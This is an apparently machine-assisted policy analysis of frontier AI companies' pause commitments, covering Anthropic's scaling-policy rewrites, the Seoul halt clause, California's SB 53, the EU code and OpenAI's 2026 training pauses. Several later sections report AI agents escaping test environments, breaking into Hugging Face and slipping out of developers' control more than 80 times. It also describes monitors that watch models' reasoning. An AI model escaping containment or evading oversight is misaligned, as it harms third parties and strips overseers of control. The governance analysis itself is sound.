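There is a reasonable argument that competitor clauses encourage companies to halt. If B knows that A will resume as soon as B continues, B can no longer expect to get 20 by continuing alone. It gets 10 if both halt and 0 if both continue, so it does better to halt. But this works only if A can quickly see what B is doing, and it doesn't restrain a company that has already gone ahead.

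### Anthropic's promise to pause, 2023 to 2025

Anthropic's first Responsible Scaling Policy, in September 2023, used a series of AI Safety Levels, or ASLs, with stricter safeguards at each level. It defined ASL-2 and ASL-3 in some detail but left ASL-4 and above largely undefined, because it was hard to specify the right safeguards for models several generations away. The company would pause if a model was going to reach the next level before the safeguards were ready.

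Anthropic retained its public promise through three policy revisions that it would neither train nor deploy a model that could cause a catastrophe unless its safeguards would keep the risks at an acceptable level. When version 2.0 widened the competitor exception, Anthropic wrote in the changelog that it was "maintaining our commitment". Version 2.1, in March 2025, changed some of the thresholds.

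Version 2.2 of Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy, which took effect on 14 May 2025, narrowed the threats that ASL-3 security had to protect against. The standard had already excluded highly sophisticated insiders working for a foreign state. The new version excluded all sophisticated insiders and any insider compromised by a state. Anthropic began applying ASL-3 protections to a model the same month.

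Anthropic explained the revision by saying that the relevant dangers did not depend much on theft by a few skilled employees. For weapons, it worried more about large numbers of users getting past a model's refusals. That may well be right, but the revision also shows that a company can avoid a pause either by building the safeguards it needs or by redefining them. Anthropic did not have to use its competitor exception to do so.

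### The rewrite of February 2026

Version 3.0 of Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy took effect on 24 February 2026 and dropped the promise to pause. For each threshold, Anthropic now lists what it plans to do regardless of other companies, along with its more ambitious recommendations for the whole industry.

A company's own plans can differ greatly from what it recommends for the industry. For models that could help create novel biological weapons, Anthropic plans to extend its existing protections to more uses and to give policymakers ideas for detecting and responding to such threats. It recommends that developers across the industry make a strong argument that their models won't make a catastrophe significantly more likely. This would probably require security close to the fourth of five levels on a scale devised by RAND, an American research organisation. At that level, a company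 could protect its model weights from theft by hostile states.

Anthropic introduced three other measures to make up for the lost commitment. The first is a Frontier Safety Roadmap, a public list of goals for improving its safeguards. These are not "hard commitments", but Anthropic promises to grade its own progress and to try not to lower a goal just because it can't reach it. By 2 April 2026, it had completed two of the goals by launching several ambitious security research projects and writing an internal report on how its data retention policies affect its safeguards. Both were fairly easy, since launching a research project is much easier than solving the problem it addresses.

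Anthropic also promised to publish Risk Reports every three to six months. Each report estimates the risk that remains after safeguards and explains whether Anthropic thinks it has crossed its thresholds and whether the benefits justify the risks. The reports cover some models that only its own staff use. The chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer, the employee in charge of the policy, decide whether the assessment is adequate and how development or deployment should proceed.

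A stricter procedure applies if Anthropic wants to go ahead mainly because its rivals' models are dangerous anyway. Both the board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust, whose trustees appoint some of the company's directors, must then approve the report. If Anthropic thinks AI systems like its own are creating a high level of risk across the industry, it must also compare its safeguards with its competitors' and describe what it has done to encourage regulation. So Anthropic may continue when the risk is high, as long as it explains why and its own governing bodies approve.

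The third addition is an appendix of commitments that depend on competitors. In two situations, Anthropic promises to delay development and deployment if necessary:

- **Anthropic is clearly ahead.** It has a "highly capable" model, or will have one very soon, and there is clear evidence that no competitor will have one soon. It will then require a strong argument that it has contained the catastrophic risk.
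- **All its competitors are careful.** There is strong evidence that every competitor with such a model, or close to having one, can make a strong argument of this kind. Anthropic will then at least match their overall reduction in risk.

Anthropic makes a weaker promise if just one competitor adopts a better safeguard that Anthropic could copy at similar or lower cost. In that case, it will make a significant effort to match the safeguard but won't necessarily delay anything.

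In the two-company example, this means A promises to halt if B is out of the race, or if B has already halted or made its model safe. A promises nothing if B is close behind and careless. GovAI points out that this reverses the old arrangement, in which Anthropic started with strong safeguards and could lower them if rivals were lax. Anthropic now starts with weaker safeguards and will strengthen them if rivals do the same or if it has a clear lead.

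These commitments apply only once a model is "highly capable", meaning it crosses Anthropic's threshold for automated AI research. They may already apply, because Anthropic told investors in November 2026 that it had met that threshold, according to the filing Zinner quotes. Whether they require a delay depends on how Anthropic assesses its rivals, and Anthropic admits that it often won't have enough information to know which situation it is in.

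Version 3.0 could be read to mean that Anthropic would pause only in those two situations. On 2 April, in version 3.1, the company clarified that it remained free to pause whenever it thought this appropriate. The appendix to version 3.4, in force since 8 July, adds that Anthropic "would strongly consider pausing" in other cases too, to make its models safer. This is a statement of intent, and no finding about a model would oblige the company to act on it.

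The later versions have changed oversight more than they have changed the rules on pausing. Since version 3.2, the Long-Term Benefit Trust has been able to request an outside review of a Risk Report, and it must approve the reviewers. Until version 3.4, all Anthropic staff with regular clearance received a completely unredacted report. The company now promises one to at least 200 people and gives the rest a version with minimal redactions.

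### Why Anthropic changed its mind

In the policy itself, Anthropic gave a collective action problem as its reason. The total risk depends on several developers, so if the careful ones paused and the others didn't, the least careful would set the pace of development, and the careful ones would lose their ability to do safety research. Anthropic acknowledged this had not yet happened, but thought it likely enough to prepare for.

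In the two-company example, halting alone leaves the risk unchanged, but Anthropic thinks halting alone could make it worse. For that to be true, Anthropic has to be more careful than the companies that would replace it at the frontier, and its research has to make other companies' models safer too. Both are possible, but every developer has a reason to believe them about itself.

When Anthropic announced the rewrite, it said it had originally hoped that a model reaching a threshold would give other companies and governments clear evidence that they needed to act. Instead, it said, its models entered a "zone of ambiguity". They passed most of the quick tests of biological knowledge, so Anthropic could no longer argue strongly that the risk was low, but it couldn't show that the risk was high either. Longer laboratory studies took so much time that stronger models were available before they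 finished.

Anthropic also blamed a political climate hostile to regulation, and said some safeguards might be impossible for one company to achieve alone. RAND said its highest security level, meant to stop the most capable state attackers, was "currently not possible" and would probably need help from national security agencies. Anthropic could have kept its promise by choosing easier definitions of ASL-4 and ASL-5, but thought this would defeat the purpose of the policy.

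Holden Karnofsky, who led the rewrite, gives a franker account in *Responsible Scaling Policy v3* (2026). He had pushed for the change for about a year, and he doesn't present it as a reluctant response to politics. He mainly objects that the promise to pause distorted how Anthropic assessed risk. Staff knew that if they declared that a model had crossed one of the higher thresholds, the company would have to pause or slow down, at great cost and, in his view, with little public benefit. He felt "an enormous amount of pressure" to find that models lacked the relevant capabilities or that safeguards were on track. He doesn't think Anthropic made any unreasonable decisions as a result.

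This is a serious problem for the halt clause too, because the clause heavily penalizes a company for an honest finding about its own model. One remedy is to drop the penalty, but another is to have an independent body decide whether a model has crossed a threshold. Company staff would then have much less opportunity to avoid the penalty by shading their conclusions.

Karnofsky also argues that promises work best when the goal is ambitious but achievable. He credits the old policy with making Anthropic's models much harder to trick into helping with chemical and biological weapons. That took cooperation from many parts of the company, including people with other priorities, and the public goal helped secure it. But the goals for ASL-4 were so far out of reach that they no longer motivated anyone. Staff could either try long shots that would probably waste resources or improve security gradually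 and hope the deadline was far away.

He thinks that if Anthropic paused alone, it would probably appear to be raising a false alarm, because the evidence could stay ambiguous for a long time. He accepts that pausing alone as a warning might someday be the best option, but he doesn't want the company to commit to it in advance. He also rejects the comparison with a prisoner's dilemma. He believes some companies not far behind the frontier would see a rival's pause as an opportunity. These companies resemble the version of company B that puts the chance of a catastrophe at 2% and would rather race than halt jointly.

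Karnofsky then predicted that no frontier company would pause or slow down significantly on its own because of a policy like this. OpenAI's unilateral pauses in training later that year were too short to refute his prediction.

### Whether Anthropic broke a promise

According to GovAI, some critics complained that Anthropic had made the commitment look more binding than it was, while others argued that the commitment had been stronger than the company later suggested. Anthropic misled people about a weak promise if the first group is right, or abandoned a strong one if the second is.

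There is evidence for both views. The widened exception made every safeguard conditional in principle, and Anthropic had always reserved the right to revise the policy. But Anthropic also presented the policy as a public commitment, and many people took it as one. Karnofsky concedes that people could easily get the impression that Anthropic was "binding ourselves to the mast", and that the company was responsible for this. He regrets that people came to treat the original policy as a "sacred cow", and says he would have pushed for a much less ambitious one if he had expected that.

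In February 2026, Anthropic withdrew its promise to pause by using its power to amend the policy, not by using its competitor exception. The exception required a rival to have passed a threshold, or be about to, without equivalent safeguards, and Anthropic wrote that the situation it feared had not arisen. The terms of the promise allowed Anthropic to withdraw it before having to pause, so Anthropic didn't break them, but anyone who relied on the promise had less protection than its wording suggested.

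GovAI's assessment is mixed. Its initial reaction was "rather negative", mainly because Anthropic had become more likely to deploy models with unacceptable risks. Under the old policy, deploying a model without adequate safeguards would have brought public scrutiny and perhaps government intervention. Anthropic won't face the same response if it admits to a high risk in a Risk Report and justifies deployment anyway.

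GovAI became more positive after looking at Anthropic's alternatives. The company could have kept the promise and paused, which would have meant falling behind. It could also have kept the promise and later used its exception, which would have given the company a reason to understate the risk it was adding. Dropping the promise openly and adding new measures seemed better to GovAI than either. GovAI had already doubted that Anthropic would pause, so it saw the change as a smaller loss than others did. It also gave the company credit for keeping its existing safeguards and for reporting on models that only its staff use.

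GovAI still had several criticisms. Anthropic sets its own goals, grades its own progress and decides what to redact, and it needs outside review only in narrow circumstances. GovAI thought Anthropic could have made more promises that don't depend on rivals, such as a minimum level of staffing for safety work or board approval for every model above a certain capability. Other companies might also use the rewrite as an excuse to weaken their own frameworks without becoming more transparent in return.

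GovAI's comparison of the three options is persuasive if Anthropic would not have paused, but less so if the promise had some chance of working, because employees, journalists and governments can try to hold a company to even a doubtful commitment.

### Whether the rewrite is compatible with the Seoul commitments

Anthropic signed the Seoul commitments while its first policy was in force, and it remains a signatory. The commitments are a promise to governments, separate from the company's own policy, so their halt clause still applied after Anthropic deleted the pause commitment from its policy.

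The best defence of Anthropic's rewrite of its policy is the preamble to the AGORA text, under which companies' approaches to all eight paragraphs "may evolve" if they publish their reasons. Anthropic published the new policy with a changelog and a long explanation, which satisfies the preamble's requirement for openness. The rewrite is permissible if a company's approach to paragraph IV includes the decision whether to halt at all.

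The opposing argument is that a company may change how it carries out a promise but not abandon it. The preamble refers to approaches to "meeting" the three outcomes, the first of which is that companies manage risks effectively. A signatory might therefore revise its tests, thresholds or decision process, but would still have to stop when it could not keep a risk below its threshold. Otherwise the words "commit not to develop or deploy" would add nothing, because any company could cancel them by publishing an explanation.

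On this stricter reading, Anthropic's policy conflicts with paragraph IV, which calls for processes under which a company continues only if it assesses that residual risks would stay below its thresholds. Anthropic's process for considering arguments about rivals allows it to continue even when the absolute risk is high. The halt clause makes no exception for careful reasoning or senior approval.

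Anthropic might have avoided the conflict by changing its thresholds. The Seoul text allows companies to base them on "other relevant risk factors", so a company could try to define a risk as intolerable only if its model makes the world more dangerous than rivals' models already have. This definition would satisfy the wording but remove most of the protection, because the company would never have to halt over a danger that others had already created. Anthropic's thresholds instead describe what models can do and how people use them.

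Anthropic has not said in its policy documents whether the pledge binds companies together or one by one. It did not mention the Seoul commitments when it announced the rewrite of its policy, and it does not mention them in version 3.4 or the changelog. But in November 2026 it signed the Paris Declaration, which lists them among its foundations. The stricter reading fits the wording of the halt clause better, but the preamble is loose enough for Anthropic to defend itself, and nobody has the authority to settle the dispute.

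### Proposals for joint restraint in 2026

If a company would lose too much by halting alone, companies could try to slow down together. On 28 July 2026, more than 1,100 employees of AI companies asked the US government to support an international effort to do so. Their open letter, *Pacing the Frontier*, called for tools to "deliberately pace" automated AI development.

Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, took up the idea in September in *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026). He thought companies should slow down because AI was increasingly helping to build its successors, which had sped up progress since about the summer, and because OpenAI's agents had attacked Hugging Face. He feared that in 6 to 12 months, an equally misaligned but more capable group of agents could take over much of the internet's infrastructure and do hundreds of billions of dollars in damage.

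He proposed three steps, which companies and governments need not take strictly in order:

- **Embedded evaluators.** Outside evaluators working inside each frontier company check whether it keeps its safety commitments and report incidents.
- **Coordination among democracies.** Companies in democratic countries agree on common safety standards and limits on the rate of unchecked progress.
- **Global coordination.** Democratic governments try to reach agreements with authoritarian ones, as far as they can verify compliance.

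Anthropic committed to only the first step on its own. The other two depend on other companies or governments, which fits the reasoning behind its rewrite. The first step could still help with the other two, because evaluators inside several companies could confirm whether each was keeping to an agreement. Without that confirmation, neither company in the two-company example could safely halt based only on the other's promise.

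Amodei says pacing doesn't mean halting training or technical progress. He wants companies to take enough time to make their models safe, and outside evaluators to confirm that they have. He thinks a slowdown in 2023 would have achieved little, because researchers couldn't learn much about the dangers of capable agents from the weak models of the time. Current models behave badly in ways that researchers can study, so he thinks an extra year or two before AI reaches critical capabilities could greatly reduce the risk.

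Competitors quickly backed the proposal. Two days later, Gibson (2026) reported in *AI leaders join call for a slowdown in new developments* that the leaders of some of the largest AI companies had joined the call. They included Sam Altman of OpenAI, Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind and Elon Musk, according to Axios's *AI leaders beg* (December 2026). All three run companies that signed the Seoul commitments, so each company had already promised to stop by itself if it could not control a risk.

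OpenAI's proposal that developers document the safety of a frontier training run before continuing it could serve as a common check. If every company did this, rivals and governments could better judge who was being careful. It would also help Anthropic decide whether its competitors' safety arguments were strong enough to trigger its own commitments. But each company would still be assessing itself, and companies could disagree about what counts as good evidence.

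By November, Amodei had turned to legislation. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026), he argues that the size of the risk depends on the choices of developers and of the societies that govern them, including whether developers are "willing (or required)" to hold a model back. He still opposes a general pause, but he wants mandatory risk assessments, outside testing and evaluators inside companies. Under his proposal, governments could block risky training, and a company would wait perhaps 60 to 90 days before using a much stronger model to help build the next one.

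Legislation would rule out the outcomes in the two-company example in which only one company stops. A wait that applies to every company delays each one but leaves their relative positions much the same. But it is weaker than the halt clause, because a company could resume when the wait ended even if its safeguards were inadequate. The power to block training is closer to what the companies promised in Seoul, and would give the decision to someone other than the developer.

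These proposals also partly answer GovAI's complaint in March that Anthropic wasn't pushing hard enough for regulation. If the company believes that only collective action can keep the risk down, its efforts to bring about that action matter more than its promises about its own conduct.

The reaction to the November plan was cooler than in September. Terry (2026), in *Dario Amodei Again Urges Congress to Regulate AI*, described a "chilly reception" outside Anthropic. Axios reported in *AI leaders beg* that David Sacks, an adviser to President Trump, called the plan "regulatory capture". He objects that a leading company could use regulation to protect itself from competitors. Anthropic does have an interest in rules that resemble its existing practices, which a newer company might find much harder to meet. Limiting the rules to the most capable models would reduce this problem, and Anthropic's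 policy recommends sparing smaller developers unnecessary work. Critics can also assess the rules' effects separately from Anthropic's motives, and the effects matter more.

Politics may be a bigger obstacle. Stanton (2026), in *Anthropic CEO names 5 principles for AI rules as Democrats eye oversight*, reports that legislation had largely stalled under the Republicans and that Trump had dismissed calls for regulation. Democrats will control both houses of Congress from January 2027 and may pass a bill, but the White House could still resist it.

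American rules would also leave Chinese developers free to continue, and Amodei acknowledges that agreements with authoritarian governments would be hard to verify. If American companies slowed down and Chinese ones didn't, the American companies together would be in the same position as company A if it halted alone, although a large enough lead would let them slow down for a while without falling behind.

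## What law adds to a voluntary pledge

A company that breaks the Seoul commitments faces no penalty. The text does not appoint an inspector, set up a complaints procedure or require the British and South Korean governments to check compliance. The best-known counts of which companies have published a framework come from METR and other outside researchers. If either government has kept its own count, it has not been visibly used in the debate.

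A law could order companies to halt when a risk is too high, or it could hold each company to its own written commitments. American legislators have chosen the second approach, which requires a halt only if the company promised one in writing. The EU has come closer to ordering halts directly.

| Instrument | Start date | Is there a duty to halt? | Largest penalty |
|---|---|---|---|
| California's SB 53 | 1 January 2026 | Only if the company's own framework contains one | $1 million per violation |
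| New York's RAISE Act | 1 January 2027 | Only if the company's own framework contains one | $1 million, or $3 million for repeat violations |
| EU code of practice | Duties from August 2025, enforcement from August 2026 | Yes, unless the company finds the risk acceptable | Under the AI Act, 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher |
| South Korea's AI Basic Act | 22 January 2026 | No, only to assess and reduce risk | 30 million won (about $20,000) |
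| China's generative AI measures | 15 August 2023 | No, but regulators can suspend a public service | Suspension, plus penalties under other laws |
| White House accord | 29 September 2026 | None reported | None |

### California's SB 53

SB 53, the Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, was the first American law on frontier AI safety, according to Goodwin's *California Moves to Regulate Frontier AI With a Focus on Catastrophic Risk* (2025). It applies to developers that train a model with more than 10^26 computing operations, and it places the most requirements on those with more than $500 million in yearly revenue. That group includes the largest American signatories of the Seoul commitments but not a small developer like Magic.

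These large developers must "write, implement, and clearly and conspicuously publish" a safety framework, according to the bill's digest on CalMatters. The requirement to implement the framework is important because failing to comply with it carries a civil penalty, according to an analysis for the California Legislature. A promise to halt therefore becomes enforceable once a company puts it in its framework.

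A company doesn't have to include the pledge to halt in its framework. The framework must describe the company's thresholds and mitigations, and how the company reviews them before releasing a model or using one extensively in-house. The law doesn't set the level of the thresholds or specify what a company must do if its mitigations prove inadequate.

A company may also weaken its framework, but it must publish the new version and its reasons within 30 days of any material change. A company whose model had just crossed a threshold could therefore raise the threshold, release the model and explain the change a few weeks later. On a plain reading, it would have complied throughout, as long as it was honest. The Seoul preamble gives companies much the same freedom, but without the deadline.

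The fines are small compared with the cost of halting. Legislators cut the maximum from $10 million to $1 million while the bill was in progress, according to a second analysis for the California Legislature. The company in the earlier example would lose $5 billion by halting, which is 5,000 times the maximum fine for one violation. A court might count several violations, but it would have to count thousands before the fines alone changed the company's decision.

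The protection for whistleblowers may matter more, because employees can often tell whether a company skipped a step in its own procedure and outsiders rarely can. Steptoe's *California Is Instituting New Compliance Obligations* notes that the law lets whistleblowers sue if their employer retaliates. The round of amendments that reduced the fines also removed this protection for contractors.

### Two bans on release that did not survive

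California's legislature had passed a stricter bill, SB 1047, in 2024, but Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it. The bill would have barred a developer from releasing a covered model if there was an unreasonable risk that the model would cause or materially enable critical harm. This prohibition would have applied regardless of what the company's own framework contained. It matched only the deployment half of the halt clause, because the bill still allowed training and testing.

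New York's RAISE Act, as the state legislature passed it in June 2025, prohibited deployment where it would create an unreasonable risk of critical harm. Governor Kathy Hochul signed the act that December, after legislators agreed to amendments that brought it close to California's SB 53. The prohibition was the main provision removed. The act still requires developers to publish and follow a framework and to report serious incidents within 72 hours.

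Dropping these bans would remove the liability but still leave developers to judge what counts as an "unreasonable risk". There is a decent argument for dropping them, because the term is vague and nobody can yet estimate the risks reliably, so a developer could face ruinous liability for a judgement on which experts disagree.

### The European code of practice

The EU's AI Act requires providers of the most capable general-purpose models to assess and mitigate "systemic risks", which include the severe risks the Seoul signatories had in mind. A voluntary code of practice, published in July 2025, describes one way to do this. A company that follows the code can rely on it to demonstrate compliance, while a company that doesn't sign it has to show that its own methods are adequate.

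Measures 4.1 and 4.2, which cover whether to proceed, closely resemble paragraphs II and IV of the Seoul text. Under Measure 4.1, a company defines and justifies measurable tiers of risk and uses them, with a safety margin, to determine whether its model's risk is acceptable. Under Measure 4.2, it proceeds with developing, selling or using the model only if it has determined that the risk is acceptable. Otherwise it must first reduce the risk and, if necessary, withhold, restrict or recall the model.

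Measure 4.2 is the closest thing in law to the halt clause, and it is stricter in two respects. First, a company may not go ahead unless it can find the risk acceptable, so the measure covers even risks that nobody can measure. Second, it applies when a company can foresee that the risk will soon become unacceptable, so the company shouldn't wait until it does.

The company still decides what level of risk is acceptable, but unlike under the Seoul commitments, a regulator can question that decision. Since 2 August 2026, the European Commission has been able to enforce the EU AI Act's rules on general-purpose models. It can evaluate a model itself, demand mitigations, and require the provider to restrict, withdraw or recall the model. A company with $20 billion in yearly turnover could be fined up to $600 million, 600 times California's maximum for one violation.

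The Commission's power over development is less certain. The Act excludes research, testing and development before a model goes on the market, although the code's procedures start during training. If a company never intended to sell a dangerous model in Europe and used it only in its own American offices, the Commission probably could not force it to stop.

Eight of the twenty Seoul signatories were on the Commission's August 2025 list of companies that had signed the whole code: Amazon, Anthropic, Cohere, Google, IBM, Microsoft, Mistral AI and OpenAI. xAI signed only the chapter on safety and security, which contains both measures. Meta refused to sign, arguing that the code went beyond the Act. It remains subject to the Act but has not accepted Measure 4.2.

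### The South Korean and Chinese signatories

Naver and Samsung are subject to South Korea's AI Basic Act, which requires developers of models trained with at least 10^26 operations to identify, assess and mitigate risks throughout each model's life and to have a system for dealing with accidents. The science ministry can order a company to stop or correct a violation of these duties. But the law doesn't define a level of risk at which development must end, so it gives Naver no particular reason to add the capability threshold that its framework lacks. The government also promised a grace period of at least a year before imposing fines.

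Chinese law, by contrast, lets the state intervene before a product reaches the public. Under the 2023 measures on generative AI, a company whose service could influence public opinion has to pass a security assessment and register its algorithm. Regulators can also order a service suspended. Zhipu, MiniMax and 01.AI therefore have less freedom over release than their American competitors. But the assessments deal largely with prohibited content, not with whether a model could help someone build a weapon, and the measures exempt research and development that a company doesn't offer to the Chinese public. Neither Chinese nor American law would require a developer to stop training a model because it had crossed the developer's own threshold.

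### The first allegation under SB 53

The first public test of California's law came five weeks after it took effect, when OpenAI released GPT-5.3-Codex on 5 February 2026. OpenAI's *GPT‑5.3‑Codex System Card* (2026) describes the model as the company's most capable coding agent to date. Sam Altman said it was the first model to reach the High level for cybersecurity in OpenAI's Preparedness Framework.

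The Midas Project, a watchdog group, alleged that OpenAI had broken the law with this release (Nolan, 2026, *OpenAI disputes watchdog’s claim it violated California’s new AI safety law*). The framework requires safeguards against misaligned behaviour, such as deception or sabotage of safety research, for models with High cyber capability. The Midas Project said OpenAI did not appear to have put these safeguards in place before deployment.

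OpenAI replied that it was confident it had complied. It called the framework's wording "ambiguous" and said the safeguards were necessary only if High cyber capability occurred "in conjunction with" long-range autonomy, the ability to work independently for extended periods. Its tests and its Safety Advisory Group had found that the model lacked this autonomy. OpenAI had included this interpretation in the safety report released with the model.

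Nathan Calvin, general counsel of the advocacy group Encode, did not find the documents ambiguous. The Midas Project added that OpenAI could not prove the model lacked autonomy, since an earlier, weaker model already led the rankings for completing tasks independently. OpenAI conceded that it had no definitive way to measure autonomy and relied on proxies.

The critics have the stronger argument about timing. If OpenAI knew that the wording was unclear, it could have amended the framework before the release, and SB 53 makes amending easy. It is harder to say whether OpenAI broke the law, because that depends on what the framework meant, and a court might accept a reasonable reading by the company that wrote it. Good faith alone might not protect OpenAI, because SB 53's exemption for reasonable statements made in good faith applies to the ban on misleading statements, not to the duty to follow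 one's framework.

The attorney general's office told Nolan that it could neither confirm nor deny an investigation. Tyler Johnston, founder of the Midas Project, thought the alleged violation was especially embarrassing because the law requires so little: "basically just adopt a voluntary safety plan of your choice", change it when needed and don't lie about it.

### Why companies now publish two frameworks

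On 28 May 2026 OpenAI published its *Frontier Governance Framework*, which it presents as its framework under SB 53 and the public summary of its framework for the EU code. OpenAI also kept its Preparedness Framework, which OpenAI (2026) still describes as the foundation for managing the most serious risks, including through practices that go beyond legal requirements. Anthropic had divided its policies in the same way in December 2025, when it published a Frontier Compliance Framework for SB 53 and kept its Responsible Scaling Policy as a voluntary document.

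Some of the reasons are practical. The laws have their own definitions and apply to models above a certain amount of training computation, a threshold the Preparedness Framework doesn't use. SB 53 defines a catastrophe as more than 50 deaths or $1 billion in damage from one incident, a much lower bar than the severe harm in OpenAI's voluntary framework. The legal document also covers harmful manipulation, which the EU code requires, although OpenAI had removed persuasion from the voluntary framework. OpenAI calls its approach to harmful manipulation exploratory and has not yet set tiers for it.

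For cyberattacks and for biological and chemical weapons, the legal framework's upper two tiers are nearly identical to High and Critical in the voluntary Preparedness Framework, but their consequences differ. Under the legal framework, OpenAI promises not to deploy a model without further mitigations if the remaining risk exceeds acceptable levels. In the Preparedness Framework, OpenAI goes further and promises to halt development of a Critical model until it has specified adequate safeguards. The legal framework contains no such promise. It allows OpenAI to approve continued development when the risk is acceptable, which implies that OpenAI might not approve it otherwise, but a prosecutor would have to build a case on that implication.

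The legal framework is also narrower in scope. It covers models that OpenAI has deployed externally and, "in some cases", internal use, where the danger is that a model circumvents oversight. A model can do a great deal of harm while still in training, before the framework covers it.

So the stricter half of OpenAI's promise is now in the document less likely to be enforceable under SB 53. Anthropic's promise to pause, which it deleted in its February 2026 rewrite, was also outside its compliance framework. If the law covers only the compliance framework, California's rules on changing a framework did not apply to that deletion.

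This is partly a predictable effect of the law. Once a company can be fined for breaking a promise, its lawyers will want fewer and vaguer promises. A separate voluntary policy at least gives its safety staff a place to set a higher standard, but a reader who sees a firm commitment to halt has to check which document it is in.

### The gap during training

The weakness became obvious in July 2026, when models in internal testing at OpenAI escaped their test environment and broke into Hugging Face. Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI asks California to strengthen SB 53 after the hack*, relays Politico's finding that the incident fell outside California's disclosure and enforcement rules. Anthropic and Meta disclosed similar escapes within days, and those didn't trigger the law either. Pho (2026), in *California's first AI safety law didn't cover the first rogue AI hacks*, reports that the state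 considered the Hugging Face attack below the reporting threshold.

The late amendments probably explain this. They narrowed some categories of reportable incident to those that cause actual harm, and under the final law, loss of control is reportable only if it causes death or bodily injury. They also removed risk assessments of internally used models from public view. Developers instead send summaries to the state's emergency services office, which keeps them confidential.

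In August, OpenAI, which had opposed SB 53, asked California to extend it to models in training and evaluation. Under the proposal, developers would have to monitor these models for behavior that could breach a third party's security and expose its confidential information. This would help regulators learn of an escape, but would not require anyone to stop the training run.

Attorney General Rob Bonta acted against OpenAI without waiting for an amendment. His office served a subpoena on the company in late September, according to the California Department of Justice's *As Part of Ongoing Investigation, Attorney General Bonta Serves Investigative Subpoena* (2026), and he sued on 16 November. The cover of the department's *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* cites state laws on unfair competition and public nuisance, both far older than SB 53. Bonta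 alleges that OpenAI lacked adequate safeguards when testing models it knew to be dangerous, misled the public about its precautions and "failed to comply with its own internal policies". He also alleges that OpenAI has admitted losing control of its agents more than 80 times during testing.

Barmann (2026) reports in *California AG Sues OpenAI For 'Public Nuisance,' Lack of Oversight* that Bonta wants a court to order OpenAI to stop such testing. OpenAI answered that the suit appeared to single it out over a problem every major AI lab had identified.

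If the suit succeeds, older law will have done more to make companies halt than the statute written for frontier AI. A nuisance claim doesn't depend on what a company promised, so a company cannot escape it by editing a framework. The unfair competition claim depends partly on promises and could cover voluntary ones, because a company that publicly promises to halt and then carries on may have misled its customers, whichever document contains the promise. That reasoning might extend to the Seoul commitments, but it is untested, and applying it would give companies another reason to promise less.

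Private groups have tried a more sweeping approach. On 12 November a coalition of online safety and consumer organisations sued five leading AI companies to halt further development, according to LAist's *Advocacy groups sue AI giants to freeze new models* (2026).

### The White House accord

The federal government has preferred voluntary agreements. Its framework for reviewing frontier systems, based on an executive order of 2 June 2026, is voluntary. The framework was still unpublished in September, when advocacy groups asked for its release in ARI's *Coalition Letter re Public Release of WH AI Framework* (2026). Outsiders therefore could not tell what the government would do if a review found a model too dangerous.

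On 29 September President Trump published the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. "Super intelligence" is his preferred name for AI in general. *AISN #83* (Hiscott and Hendrycks, 2026) lists six signatories: OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, xAI and Nvidia. All six had signed the Seoul commitments. Later reports name SpaceX in place of xAI.

Free Press Journal's *US President Donald Trump, Tech Giants Sign 'Morally Binding' Frontier AI Safety* lists the accord's four layers as safety controls, internal monitoring, independent audits and board oversight. Duball, in *White House, major AI developers reach 'morally binding' safety commitments*, describes the accord as a continuation of self-regulation. As reported, none of the four layers requires the companies to stop developing or releasing a model, though they had pledged in Seoul to do so when risks could not be mitigated.

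The accord had no dates until 3 December, when the companies met the administration's AI task force. Faisal (2026) reports in *Trump's AI Task Force Gives Six Tech Giants Until Dec 31* that by 31 December each company must set up an internal team to monitor the safety of its models and hire an external auditor to do the same. Faisal notes that there is no penalty for missing the deadline. Standards for the controls and reviews by company boards follow in January 2027, according to Stan (2026) in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’*.

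An auditor with good access could still help with the halt clause by checking whether a model had crossed a threshold. But the companies will hire the auditors about a month before the standards are due, and the accord gives auditors no power to halt a model, even if they conclude that it should be halted.

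## OpenAI's training pauses of August and September 2026

OpenAI paused some of its model training twice in 2026, once in the summer and once in September, without an order from any regulator. Forlini (2026) reported in *OpenAI says it paused AI training for two weeks* that the company had never before paused development over a safety concern. The pauses show how one signatory responded when its safeguards fell behind its models. In both cases OpenAI stopped until it had better safeguards, whereas the halt clause concerns models that no available safeguard can make safe enough.

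### From the first warning to Astra's release

After OpenAI's models broke into Hugging Face in July, the company stopped running frontier models in its research clusters wherever they could execute code or use tools that might reach the internet. It soon allowed code to run again in a more limited and secure way, then reviewed the remaining jobs one by one to decide which could resume. In early August Michael Dalton, a member of its technical staff, told a security conference that the company was "consciously slowing down research to enhance security", according to Axios' *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities*.

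Meanwhile OpenAI was testing Astra, an upcoming model that had no part in the Hugging Face incident. On the evening of 6 August, after a few days of results, OpenAI concluded that it could not rule out a Critical rating for cybersecurity, the level at which a model can attack well-defended systems on its own. It announced this the next day. It stopped only the internal work on Astra that did not yet meet stricter controls, including isolated test environments, restricted network access and stronger protection for the model's weights. A White House official told Axios that OpenAI had voluntarily informed the administration that it planned to delay the release.

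The public learned on 18 August that OpenAI had paused reinforcement learning for two weeks on its latest models intended for deployment. In this stage of training, a model learns from rewards for doing tasks well. OpenAI's largest planned reinforcement learning run was still on hold, as were a significant number of Astra jobs that engineers first had to move to more secure systems. Smaller training runs, evaluations, other research and product work continued. OpenAI moved safety and alignment work to the more secure systems first.

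The large run restarted on 28 August, although some smaller experimental runs stayed on hold. On 1 September OpenAI confirmed that Astra was Critical and said its safeguards "sufficiently minimize" the risk of severe harm. It released the model two days later as GPT-6 Astra, 27 days after first announcing that the model might be Critical.

### What the August measures cost

OpenAI's most precise figure is for monitoring, which adds roughly 20% to the computing power used to run the model in a training job, though the proportion varies a lot between jobs. Detectors inspect the model's internal activity as it produces each piece of text, and pass anything suspicious to slower automated investigators, which examine the model's reasoning and actions. Unlike the two-week delay, this extra computing is ongoing.

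OpenAI did not say how much the delay itself cost. Forlini cites outside experts who put the computing cost of investigating the July incident at $4 million to $15 million. That estimate excludes the lost weeks of training, which may well have cost more, but nobody outside the company can calculate how much.

### The evidence on Astra

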